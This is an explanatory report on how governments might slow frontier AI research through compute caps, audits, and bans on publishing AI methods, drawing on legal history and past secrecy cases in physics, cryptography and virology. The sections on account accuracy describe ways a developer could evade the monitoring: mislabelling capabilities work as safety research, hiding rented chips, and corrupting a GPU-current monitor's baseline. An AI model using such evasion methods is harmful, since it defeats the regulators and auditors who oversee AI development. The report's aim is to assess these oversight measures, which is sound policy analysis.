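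Capping research at a percentage of a company's compute is a weak limit if the company keeps buying chips. A cut from 66 to 20 per cent leaves less than a third of the original research compute. But if the company's total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's AI capacity recently did, its research compute would return to the original amount after about 15 months. The company could also do more research in the same number of chip-hours by reducing waste. Epoch AI notes that experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

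Dean and Larsen themselves expect only a temporary effect. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the start of rapid self-improvement by AI systems by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent a disaster, and would use the time to negotiate something more durable.

### What counts as research on capabilities?

The auditors would still have to decide which jobs fall under the cap. Dean and Larsen count any job that helps make AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and running AI agents to help with either. They acknowledge that there is no precise definition and that many cases will be borderline.

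Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower rule that lets companies use the remaining compute for safety research and serving customers. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss something that speeds up AI development. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible, which is sensible for a rule about totals but would leave out a small experiment that led to something like the transformer.

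Lifland and colleagues suggest avoiding much of the argument by setting minimum shares of compute for other uses. For example, a company might have to use 70 per cent of its compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. Auditors would not have to decide whether the safety research was genuine, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from it and so would gain little by disguising valuable commercial work as safety research. A government could not easily combine this with a publication ban, because any useful training method in the published work would be available to everyone.

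It is also unclear whether capabilities research is the right thing to cut. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that can take extra compute for safety from either its customers or its capabilities research. He starts from an assumed 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Taking the compute from customers, with most of the safety work done early, reduces this to 51 per cent. Of the rules tested that also cut capabilities research, the best lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. The result depends on how much lost service and delay the regulator will tolerate, and Gan assumes that safety research works. In practice, auditors would still have to tell safety research from capabilities research, or companies could relabel one as the other.

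Some proposals would apply a limit only when it seemed necessary. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would first define which kinds of automated AI research posed severe risks and set thresholds for them. If companies passed a threshold, policy would encourage them to move compute and staff to other work. This would avoid slowing research needlessly, but somebody would have to measure risk as well as compute.

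Another option is to restrict which AI models a company may use for research, for instance to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) judges a cap on research compute to be about as good as such a delay, or slightly better, and would ideally use both. To enforce the delay, auditors would need to know which model had done each job. They would also need to check that the company wasn't getting help from its own newer public models or from another company's.

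Cryptography may eventually help with part of this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way for a company to commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from that model. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI. But a proof about one response does not show that the company has declared all the others.

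Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks a government is likely to try something of this kind, but complains that nobody knows what it would mean in practice. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he warns that without better plans, policymakers will adopt a flawed version. Dean and Larsen's plan is a partial answer, though they published it quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

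### How accurate would the accounts be?

A company under a strict cap would have good reasons to cheat. It could label capabilities research as safety work, or rent chips from somebody else and leave them out of the database. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not withstand such cheating. Their estimate of about 6 per cent error assumes additional auditing measures, and no regulator has yet tested the method on a company trying to cheat.

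If the 6 per cent refers to the company's total compute, a company that reported using 20 per cent for capabilities research might really be using 26 per cent. That is nearly a third more than allowed, but still far below the original 66 per cent. The accounts could confirm a large cut in research, but would be much less useful for enforcing a ban on particular experiments. At a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a 6 per cent error could hide 6,000 of them, enough for 750 eight-chip servers, and many small experiments need only one server.

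Auditors also need evidence from outside the company's own database. They can measure the current flowing into each chip and compare it with earlier recordings. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a monitor that had learned only from idle chips and inference flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated training with inference, the monitor detected all 188 attempts, usually within a few seconds.

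The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that rate an auditor who monitored 1,000 chips separately would face more than a hundred false alarms an hour. A dishonest operator could corrupt the original recording by secretly training a model while the auditor was recording. The monitor could then treat later training as normal and raise no alarm. Even with a clean recording, the monitor could only show that chips supposedly serving customers were not training a model. It could not show whether declared training was for safety research or for a more capable model.

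Penalties could make up for some of these weaknesses. Dean and Larsen want companies to include the figures in their financial reports or in another document that carries legal liability. Directors who could be punished for a false figure would have a reason to check it themselves, but this would not stop executives who had decided to lie or employees who were deceiving them.

Legal liability does not reach a secret government project or an independent researcher, because neither would file a report. Finding the chips they used would require the same records, searches and informants that a training-run ban depends on. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents and a 20 per cent cap on capabilities research could use 20,000 of them for that research. The AI Futures Project's lowest estimate of how many China could hide before the United States had clear evidence is about the same.

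## Can a government stop AI research from being published?

Inspections and company accounts are ways to prevent forbidden research. A publication ban applies later, when a researcher wants to share a result. It would matter most for methods like the transformer, which any company with a large cluster could use after reading one paper.

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start by restricting the publication and funding of research, because most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed. But researchers can share a discovery in many ways, some of which are much easier to police than others.

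### Which channels could the authorities watch?

| Channel | Would the authorities see a breach? | Could they stop it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Journals and conferences | Yes | Often, if editors help |
| Preprint servers | Yes, probably within days | Only if the site screens papers |
| Public code repositories | Usually, if they recognise the method | Only if the site screens code |
| Model weights | Yes, if the release is public | Yes, at companies they monitor |
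| Talks | Yes, if public or recorded | Sometimes, from the programme |
| Private messages | Rarely | Almost never, outside monitored companies |

A government would have the most time to block a paper at a journal or conference, where review usually takes weeks or months. But AI researchers often post their papers before the review is finished on a preprint server, a website for papers that no journal has reviewed yet. A government would have to make preprint servers and code repositories screen uploads, and an author could still use a site in another country.

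Code can spread a method before a paper is published. Scher points out that computer scientists sometimes work in repositories that anyone can read, and that this would have to change for high-risk research.

The authorities would have very little time to react to a release of model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a terabyte. Someone with a gigabit connection could download it in a little over two hours, and a model with four billion parameters in about half a minute.

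Published papers are easy to find, but somebody also has to recognise which ones contain a banned method. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects and analyses scientific papers for signs of undeclared nuclear work. Scher thinks this practice would transfer well to AI, but would catch only people who break the rules openly.

Private sharing leaves much less evidence than publication. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which two researchers could exchange over dinner. The main exception is a company under inspection, where monitoring software on work computers might catch an employee who sent a method to a friend.

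*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a leak by Jack Teixeira, whom the government had cleared to handle secrets. In early 2023, Top Secret documents about the war in Ukraine circulated in chat rooms on Discord, a messaging service. The FBI found and arrested him, and he pleaded guilty the following year, but newspapers around the world had already reported what the documents contained.

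The authorities could not fully undo a breach in any of these channels. Deleting a paper from a website would only make the method harder to find. A leak in a private message is easier to contain if somebody reports it early, because few people have seen it, but a government could prevent open publication only by acting before the paper appeared.

### Stopping a paper in advance

American lawyers call a government order that stops speech before publication a prior restraint. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press, and courts strongly presume that a prior restraint violates it. A treaty would not remove this obstacle, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

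The Supreme Court applied the presumption in 1971, when it refused to let the government stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decisions about the Vietnam War. In a separate opinion, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to prove publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Later courts have treated this as the test for national-security cases.

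In 1979, the government persuaded a judge that it had met the test. The Progressive, a magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren of the Western District of Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to publish the technical parts. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work and get a bomb sooner. He did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement, since that takes a large industry and skilled scientists.

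Morland and the magazine argued that the information was already public. The judge found that some of the ideas were not public, and that picking out and combining the rest had taken skill. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, though a later court could correct that error, while wrongly allowing it could lead to a nuclear war.

He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers partly because those were historical and the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment. He thought the most important difference was that Congress had passed a law, the Atomic Energy Act, that specifically prohibited disclosing this kind of data.

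No higher court ruled on the case, so the decision does not bind other courts. According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopaedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, the government gave up after other newspapers published the information, and the magazine printed the article that November. The order delayed the article by only about eight months.

A government could use much of Judge Warren's reasoning against an AI paper. Publishing a better training method also saves rivals from dead ends, and people who fear losing control of AI think that wrongly allowing publication would be irreversible too. However, Mark and Scher expect courts to demand hard evidence of the danger. The United States had already tested hydrogen bombs when Warren ruled, but in September 2025 Mark and Scher could cite no comparable demonstration of AI's destructive power. They found no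 clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival. This is a significant concession because Scher works at MIRI, which favors restricting AI development.

The government would also struggle to show that publication would cause direct and immediate damage. Somebody would usually have to read the paper, use its method in a large training run and then misuse or lose control of the model. If the government had already banned large training runs, a magazine's lawyers could argue that enforcing that ban was a less drastic way to prevent the harm.

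A government could instead let people publish and prosecute them afterwards. That would not strictly be a prior restraint, but a law that singled out papers by subject would still have to pass strict scrutiny, which means the government would have to show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think this standard is easier to meet than the one for prior restraints, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups legal and other training without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. However, that ban covered help to particular groups, while a publication ban would cover speech to everyone.

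Prosecutors might also have to reveal more of a dangerous secret in court to prove that a paper had disclosed it. Mark and Scher report that US officials often deal with leaks through internal discipline for this reason.

### Is computer code speech?

Much AI research consists of code, which explains a method to people and also makes a computer carry it out. American courts had to consider both functions in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software.

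Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote Snuffle, an encryption program of less than four printed pages, and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed a licence for the code, a set of instructions in English, and his academic paper. It dropped the claim about the paper after he sued. Under later versions of the rules, posting code on the internet counted as exporting it if foreigners could access it.

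In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three Ninth Circuit appeal judges ruled in Bernstein's favour. They found that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code was different because it could control a computer. The judges replied that speech keeps its protection even when it also does something useful.

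The licensing rules failed partly because of flaws that a better law might avoid. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but could pass an application to the president, who had no deadline. An author who was refused a licence could not ask a court to review the decision.

The decision is not binding today. In a September 1999 order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules before they could do so.

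Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same rules over a textbook. Officials let him export a printed chapter that contained encryption code, but said he needed a licence to export it electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, reversing a lower court that had found code too functional to deserve protection. The appeals court did not decide whether the licensing rules were lawful, and sent the case back for a judge to consider the amended rules.

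Courts have since upheld many restrictions on software because of what it does. Mark and Scher's examples include programs that break copy protection and files for making untraceable guns. A government could defend a ban on sharing AI training code on the same grounds. It would find it harder to ban a paper that explained the method in English, and a reader with an AI coding agent could turn that paper into code.

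### Are model weights speech?

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write algorithms in languages such as Python, discuss them and teach them to students, but nobody reads a model's weights to learn what the developer thinks. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote in Bernstein's case that it had no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not include any, so Mark and Scher are wrong to write that the judges denied it protection. Their comparison is reasonable, but the case does not settle whether weights are protected.

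Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also argue in *Securing the Weights* that sharing model weights is conduct rather than speech, because the weights are mainly functional and people do not use them to communicate.

Others expect courts to be more protective. In a comment to the US government, quoted in the national security law publication Lawfare, a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned that export controls on publishing weights could raise First Amendment problems and "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". This argument is stronger for weights that researchers release with a paper, so that others can check the results, than for a company's commercial product.

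TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) makes a related argument, that a chatbot's output is protected speech. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons argues the same for many outputs. Lyons reports that the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to decide at an early stage, and the two sides settled before it did. Even if courts come to agree with these arguments, they could protect a model's answers without protecting the file of numbers that produced them, a distinction that Trevino and Nikolich make.

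The US government would probably find model weights easiest to restrict and papers hardest, with code somewhere in between. This helps a government that is worried about misuse of finished models, but it helps much less with slowing research, because a paper is often all that another developer needs.

### Powers the US government already has

| Power | What it covers | Could it reach AI research without a new law? |
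|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Data about nuclear weapons and materials | Only if a paper or model conveys such data |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent applications that affect national security | Yes, for an algorithm in a patent application |
| Export controls | Sharing controlled technology with foreigners | Possibly, for unpublished methods and weights |
| Terms of funding or employment | People who accept the terms | Yes, for those people |
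| Defense Production Act | Supplies needed for national defence | Probably not |

The Atomic Energy Act is the strictest of these laws. Nuclear weapons data is "born secret", meaning secret from the moment it is created, even by a private researcher with no government connection. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* (2002) describes the 1946 act and its 1954 replacement as the only US statutes to have set up a programme to restrict the spread of information. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* argues that the current act may already apply to AI models that can convey nuclear data, but the act does not cover findings such as a faster way to train a chatbot.

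Mark and Scher suggest the act as a template for a new law on AI. The new law would be harder to enforce, because a nuclear weapon requires materials that the public cannot buy, while anyone can begin developing AI on a personal computer. It would also apply to people who did not know their discovery was secret. A student who found a much better training method could break the law by telling a classmate.

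The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order inventors not to publish, or even use, what they describe in a patent application. Officials have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography, according to Scher and colleagues. But the act applies only when an inventor seeks a patent, so it doesn't cover a researcher who posts an idea online instead.

Export controls extend to conversations inside the United States, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague counts as an export. This could cover much AI research, since many researchers at American laboratories are foreign citizens. However, the ordinary rules exempt software that is publicly available or results from fundamental research. A company might need a licence to explain a secret method to one foreign engineer but not to publish it. The controls therefore do little to stop open publication and are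 most useful against private sharing, which is much harder to detect.

The government could remove the exemptions for AI, as it did for encryption software in the 1990s, but it would then face the same objections as in Bernstein's case. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a more cautious rule, which required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted models whose weights were already public. The department announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, so no court has tested it.

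Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to classify AI research or to stop developers from releasing weights openly. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency settles a question of major economic or political importance. President Biden based an order on AI safety on the Defense Production Act, and nobody had challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it. But the act is for securing supplies, and Mark and Scher think relying on it to restrict research would be too risky.

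Even with a new law, the agency in charge might be slow to decide what to ban. By Mark and Scher's count, a major rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and another 90 days in a final review, which adds up to seven or eight months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it would halve in that time. Congress could exempt the agency from these steps, but the First Amendment would still apply. To change what it banned quickly, the agency would need wide discretion, which was one of the faults the judges found in the encryption rules.

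### Reviewing papers before publication

Scher proposes that organisations and researchers doing high-risk work submit their results to the authorities before publishing them. Reviewers would check for restricted research, perhaps using an AI system to clear harmless papers quickly. According to Mark and Scher, an American licensing scheme for speech would need clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify any refusal.

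A government could probably find enough reviewers. If each of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences submitted one paper a year, and each paper took two hours to review, the work would occupy about 90 people full-time. Judging the papers correctly would probably be a bigger problem, since it would be as hard as under any other rule based on purpose. Authors would also learn from a refusal that their method was valuable, and the reviewers would hold a collection of the best forbidden ideas, which foreign spies would want to steal.

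The government has the most power to require a review before publication when the author is one of its own staff or contractors, who agree to secrecy as a condition of the job. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published without submitting it for the review his contract required. The book was already out, so the penalty served mainly to deter others.

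AI companies are the next easiest to restrict. They already decide which results employees may publish, and a government could make review before publication a condition of a contract or licence. Mark and Scher think courts may give commercial research less protection than academic research. But companies that keep their best methods secret for business reasons have little to submit, so review would have the most effect at companies that publish openly.

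Universities depend on public money, so a government could require review before publication as a condition of its research grants. But it could not use a grant to control what a university says outside the funded project, and researchers could look for private money instead. To restrict an independent researcher with no grant or employer, the government would need a law that applied to everyone, which courts would be most likely to treat as an unconstitutional prior restraint. Such a researcher could also post the paper without asking, so a review would work best for people who already intend to obey it.

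### Publication rules in Britain and China

The British government has more freedom to restrict research. Parliament could pass a publication ban, and the courts could declare it incompatible with human rights but could not strike it down. Existing law does give science some protection. Under the Export Control Act 2002, ministers may restrict ordinary scientific communication, or making information public, only as far as necessary. Patent law separately lets officials forbid the publication of a patent application that threatens national security.

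The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind Britain, allows prior restraints but examines them closely. In 1991 it ruled on orders that had stopped British newspapers from reporting the contents of Spycatcher, the memoirs of a former intelligence officer. It found the orders justified until the book came out in the United States, but not afterwards, because the information was no longer secret. By the same reasoning, a British order against an AI paper might last only until somebody posted the paper abroad.

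China has the fewest legal obstacles to stopping publication. Its law on state secrets covers science and technology, and its courts cannot overturn a statute for violating the constitution. Internet companies must already remove forbidden material, so the authorities could require Chinese websites to screen research too. In 2020 the government also began requiring companies to get a licence to export several AI technologies, including speech recognition and personalised recommendations.

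China has not used these powers to stop its AI companies from publishing. DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model and described its training methods in a public report. An American publication ban would not stop DeepSeek from doing this again, and American developers could read what it published. To prevent this, the United States would need China to join the ban, and China would need to be confident that American courts would let the US government enforce it.

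## What have past limits on publication achieved?

Governments have usually kept research out of print by asking rather than ordering, which avoids court cases. Physicists, cryptographers and flu researchers have all held back results without a court order, as did AI companies in 2026. How long each result stayed secret depended mainly on how many other people could make the same discovery and whether they all had a reason to keep it secret.

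### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1946

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and within about a year scientists had published nearly a hundred papers on the subject. Physicists made the first attempt at secrecy in spring 1939, when a group in the United States led by Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who feared a German atomic bomb, asked colleagues to stop publishing. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, reports that leading American and British physicists agreed. Frédéric Joliot, the foremost nuclear physicist in France, refused, apparently because a journal had printed a letter that one American sent before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

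In 1939, one group's refusal to withhold its results was enough to defeat an attempt to keep nuclear fission research secret. Joliot's group published measurements in April suggesting that a chain reaction was possible, and that month two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about nuclear explosives. Americans kept publishing for about another year, although some authors held back individual papers.

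In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals printed. Editors began sending it papers on uranium, and authors generally accepted its advice even though it had no legal power over them. Weart, a historian of physics, finds that self-censorship became fairly complete only more than a year after Szilard's group first attempted it. Louis Turner of Princeton asked for advice about a short paper he had written on getting energy from the common form of uranium. The paper pointed towards plutonium, the material in the Nagasaki bomb, though Turner thought it too speculative to do any harm.

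This second attempt held for the rest of the war. The editor of the *Physical Review* sent the withheld papers to be published in March 1946, according to the American Physical Society's *APS News* (2024). By then the United States had used the bomb and released Smyth's account, so there was much less to protect. Secrecy lasted partly because most of the people who could have broken it were soon doing war research and wanted Germany to lose.

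Withholding research may have slowed the German nuclear project during the Second World War. Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi withheld a finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. A German physicist tested graphite that was not pure enough and concluded that graphite would not work, and the Germans chose heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much withholding the finding mattered, because other German scientists had noticed the impurity and the army thought pure graphite was too expensive.

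Secrecy did less to stop the Soviet Union. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and warned Stalin that the Americans and British must be building a bomb. According to JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history blog, the lack of any American response to a Soviet fission paper also helped convince the Soviets. Spies later supplied the design of an American bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949.

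### Cryptography in the 1980s

Until the mid-1970s, government agencies did nearly all the serious work on codes. University researchers then began publishing encryption methods that anyone could use. This worried the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 1978 officials used patent law to impose a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but they withdrew it within months after protests.

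The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, turned to persuasion. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended that authors voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which the authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some authors took part, and the agency seldom objected.

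In 1989 the US National Security Agency objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle of Xerox that described new encryption methods. Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed not to publish it. But one of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer who opposed government control of encryption, and Gilmore posted it on the internet. Merkle presented the work at a conference the following year.

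A secret known to fewer people lasted much longer. In 1974 researchers at IBM found a powerful way to attack codes, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it to themselves after talking to the NSA. It stayed unpublished for about 16 years, until two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, discovered it independently and published it. By then universities in many countries were studying codes, so an American agency could no longer keep a method secret by asking American researchers not to publish it.

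### The H5N1 papers, 2011 to 2012

By December 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That month a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board could not compel them, but both journals held the papers back while governments looked for a way to give the details only to scientists who needed them.

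No government found a way to share the missing details only with those who needed them. In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because they saw no practical way to decide quickly who should receive the details. Fouchier had also already described his results at a conference. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, approving Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before publishing. Both papers were in print by the end of June, about six months after the board's request.

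A pause in the experiments lasted longer. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers promised to stop this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year while governments reviewed their safety rules. Few laboratories could do the work safely and most depended on public money, so colleagues and funders would probably have noticed anyone who carried on. An AI experiment on a rented server doesn't need a special building or a grant.

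### Encryption research in December 2026

The most recent case involves AI companies and the NSA. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The private talks began in the summer. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The government asked them to pause the work, and some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

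The New York Times reported the request on 3 December. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the coverage, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted the two companies to leave further research to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Faisal also cites a report that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI systems on problems that could break encryption. If so, at least one company restricted its own experiments, but VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies paused. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency was disputing accounts that it had requested a pause.

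Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed that they are keeping results secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and that they had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were adding safeguards to stop their models helping to develop new attacks, but they announced no pause in research.

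Anthropic does publish some work of this kind. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The later discoveries did affect systems in use, according to an NSA statement quoted in PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The company therefore seems to withhold attacks that could break systems people still rely on.

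At least three companies and two government bodies kept the matter out of the news for months. The NSA itself partly ended the secrecy on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected, when it urged organisations to replace vulnerable encryption immediately. The methods are still secret, so nobody can yet judge how long this restriction will last.

Revealing that a weakness exists without saying what it is has already caused trouble. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) points out that neither the companies nor the government identified the affected standards or explained whether the flaws break or only weaken them. People online guessed that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged that week and that an official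 told people not to hoard food.

Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer at MIT, supports temporarily withholding some findings but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust a code only after many experts have tried to break it. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country could contain a mathematical discovery. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies that quote her argument want to continue their research. Still, the history of differential cryptanalysis supports her, as do two companies' separate discoveries of weaknesses in recent months.

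Her advice is harder to apply to AI training methods. If researchers keep an attack on encryption secret for a year, organisations can use the year to install better encryption, and the attack then does much less harm. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own encryption by mid-2027. No similar repair would make a better training method less useful, but governments could use the delay to prepare for more capable models or negotiate a wider ban.

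### How long do AI methods stay secret?

AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training method, citing competition and safety. Scher expects that if the leading groups neither published nor leaked anything, other groups would know only what open-source developers know, which is perhaps several months behind what the leading groups know.

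Comparisons of finished models suggest a similar delay. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best models with public weights trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. But followers can catch up by buying more chips or training on a rival's answers, so methods do not necessarily spread in three months.

OpenAI's o1 is a clearer example. OpenAI released an early version in September 2024 and said it had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to teach the model to reason at length before answering. It kept the details of the training secret and did not show users the model's full reasoning. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, along with its weights and a paper on how it was trained. Chen publicly acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI must have had the method for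 some time before September, so the method probably stayed secret for more than four months.

The release of o1 also showed rivals that the approach worked. A publication ban covering papers, code and weights would still let companies sell products, and competitors can learn from what a product does which research is worth repeating. DeepSeek later ended the secrecy for everyone else by publishing its method, much as Joliot had done.

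Employees take methods with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and all eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google, although one later returned. California, where many of the leading companies are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Employees must still keep trade secrets, but it is hard to prove that someone used an idea they remembered. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) adds that researchers could move to countries that are hard to monitor or that refuse to cooperate. Barnett and Scher work at MIRI, which favors restrictions on AI development, so they have little reason to exaggerate how easily secrets leak.

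Thieves can take much more information than one person can remember. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account. The copying allegedly began in May 2022, and prosecutors say Google did not confront him until December 2023. A state that steals a method will usually want to keep it from others, so Scher thinks stolen secrets might not spread much further. They also go out of date as the leading companies improve their methods.

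Scher therefore expects secrecy to delay a covert project at first, but not to give lasting assurance that the project has made no progress. Secrecy can also delay only the use of methods that are still secret. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so a publication ban would not stop a covert project from using the transformer or the training methods that DeepSeek has already described.

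### Who would a publication ban slow?

A publication ban keeps a developer from learning about other people's discoveries, but the developer can still use its own. The laboratory that makes the most discoveries therefore loses the smallest share of its new ideas, while a small group that gets its ideas mainly from other people's papers loses almost all of them.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of three each year if everyone shared their methods. The leading laboratory makes half of that improvement, one follower makes a tenth, and other groups make the rest. No two groups find the same method, and no methods leak. The table gives the time each developer would then need to halve the compute required.

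| Who publishes | Leading laboratory | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8 months | 8 months |
| Everyone except the leading laboratory | 8 months | 15 months |
| Nobody | 15 months | 6 years |

The middle row is closest to the present, since the leading companies read what others publish and keep their own best methods secret. If a ban stopped everyone else from publishing, the leading laboratory would take twice as long to make the same progress, and the follower would take five times as long. The real difference would be smaller, because followers can rediscover methods, hire people who know them or steal them. A laboratory with many chips and AI agents can also rediscover methods that others no longer publish.

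A publication ban is a weak tool for a government worried about what the leading companies will build next, because those companies would go on improving their methods and their lead would keep growing. The ban does more to slow a hidden project with a small staff and few chips, which could otherwise use every published improvement. It would slow a major power's secret project less, because that power can use spies and could make its own companies share their methods.

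### Could inspectors manage without the papers?

Published papers also let outsiders see how fast AI is improving. Barnett's 2025 study of past discoveries could cover only published methods. Barnett now cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. With fewer papers, a government would find it even harder to decide whether its limit on training compute was low enough.

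Under a general publication ban, inspectors would also lose evidence about people, because papers show who works with whom and on what. Flerov could infer a secret project from physicists' silence because they had published so much before. If thousands of AI researchers all stopped publishing at once, the few who had joined a secret project would not stand out.

Confidential review could preserve some of this information. Researchers would still write up their results but send them to an agency or international body that kept them private. Its staff could track progress across all laboratories and notice when a known researcher stopped submitting work. The handling of the encryption discoveries shows that part of this is feasible. The companies reported them, consulted officials about what to disclose and when, and allowed the NSA to warn the public without describing the attacks.

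When review is confidential, the public has to trust the reviewers. Independent cryptographers cannot check how serious the withheld weaknesses are. VandeHei reports that the NSA also examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them without making clear why it keeps this quiet. Outsiders cannot tell whether those decisions were sensible. An agency could let independent scientists read the files if they promised secrecy, but each additional reader might leak them, as Xerox discovered.

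Review by a national agency would not help the other members of a treaty. Chinese inspectors can read American AI papers now, but the NSA would be very unlikely to show them its confidential files. An international body could give both countries access, but American companies would have to submit their most valuable methods to an organisation with Chinese staff. Fear of Chinese theft was one of the reported reasons for secrecy about the encryption research.

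## How long would a training-run ban hold if research continued?

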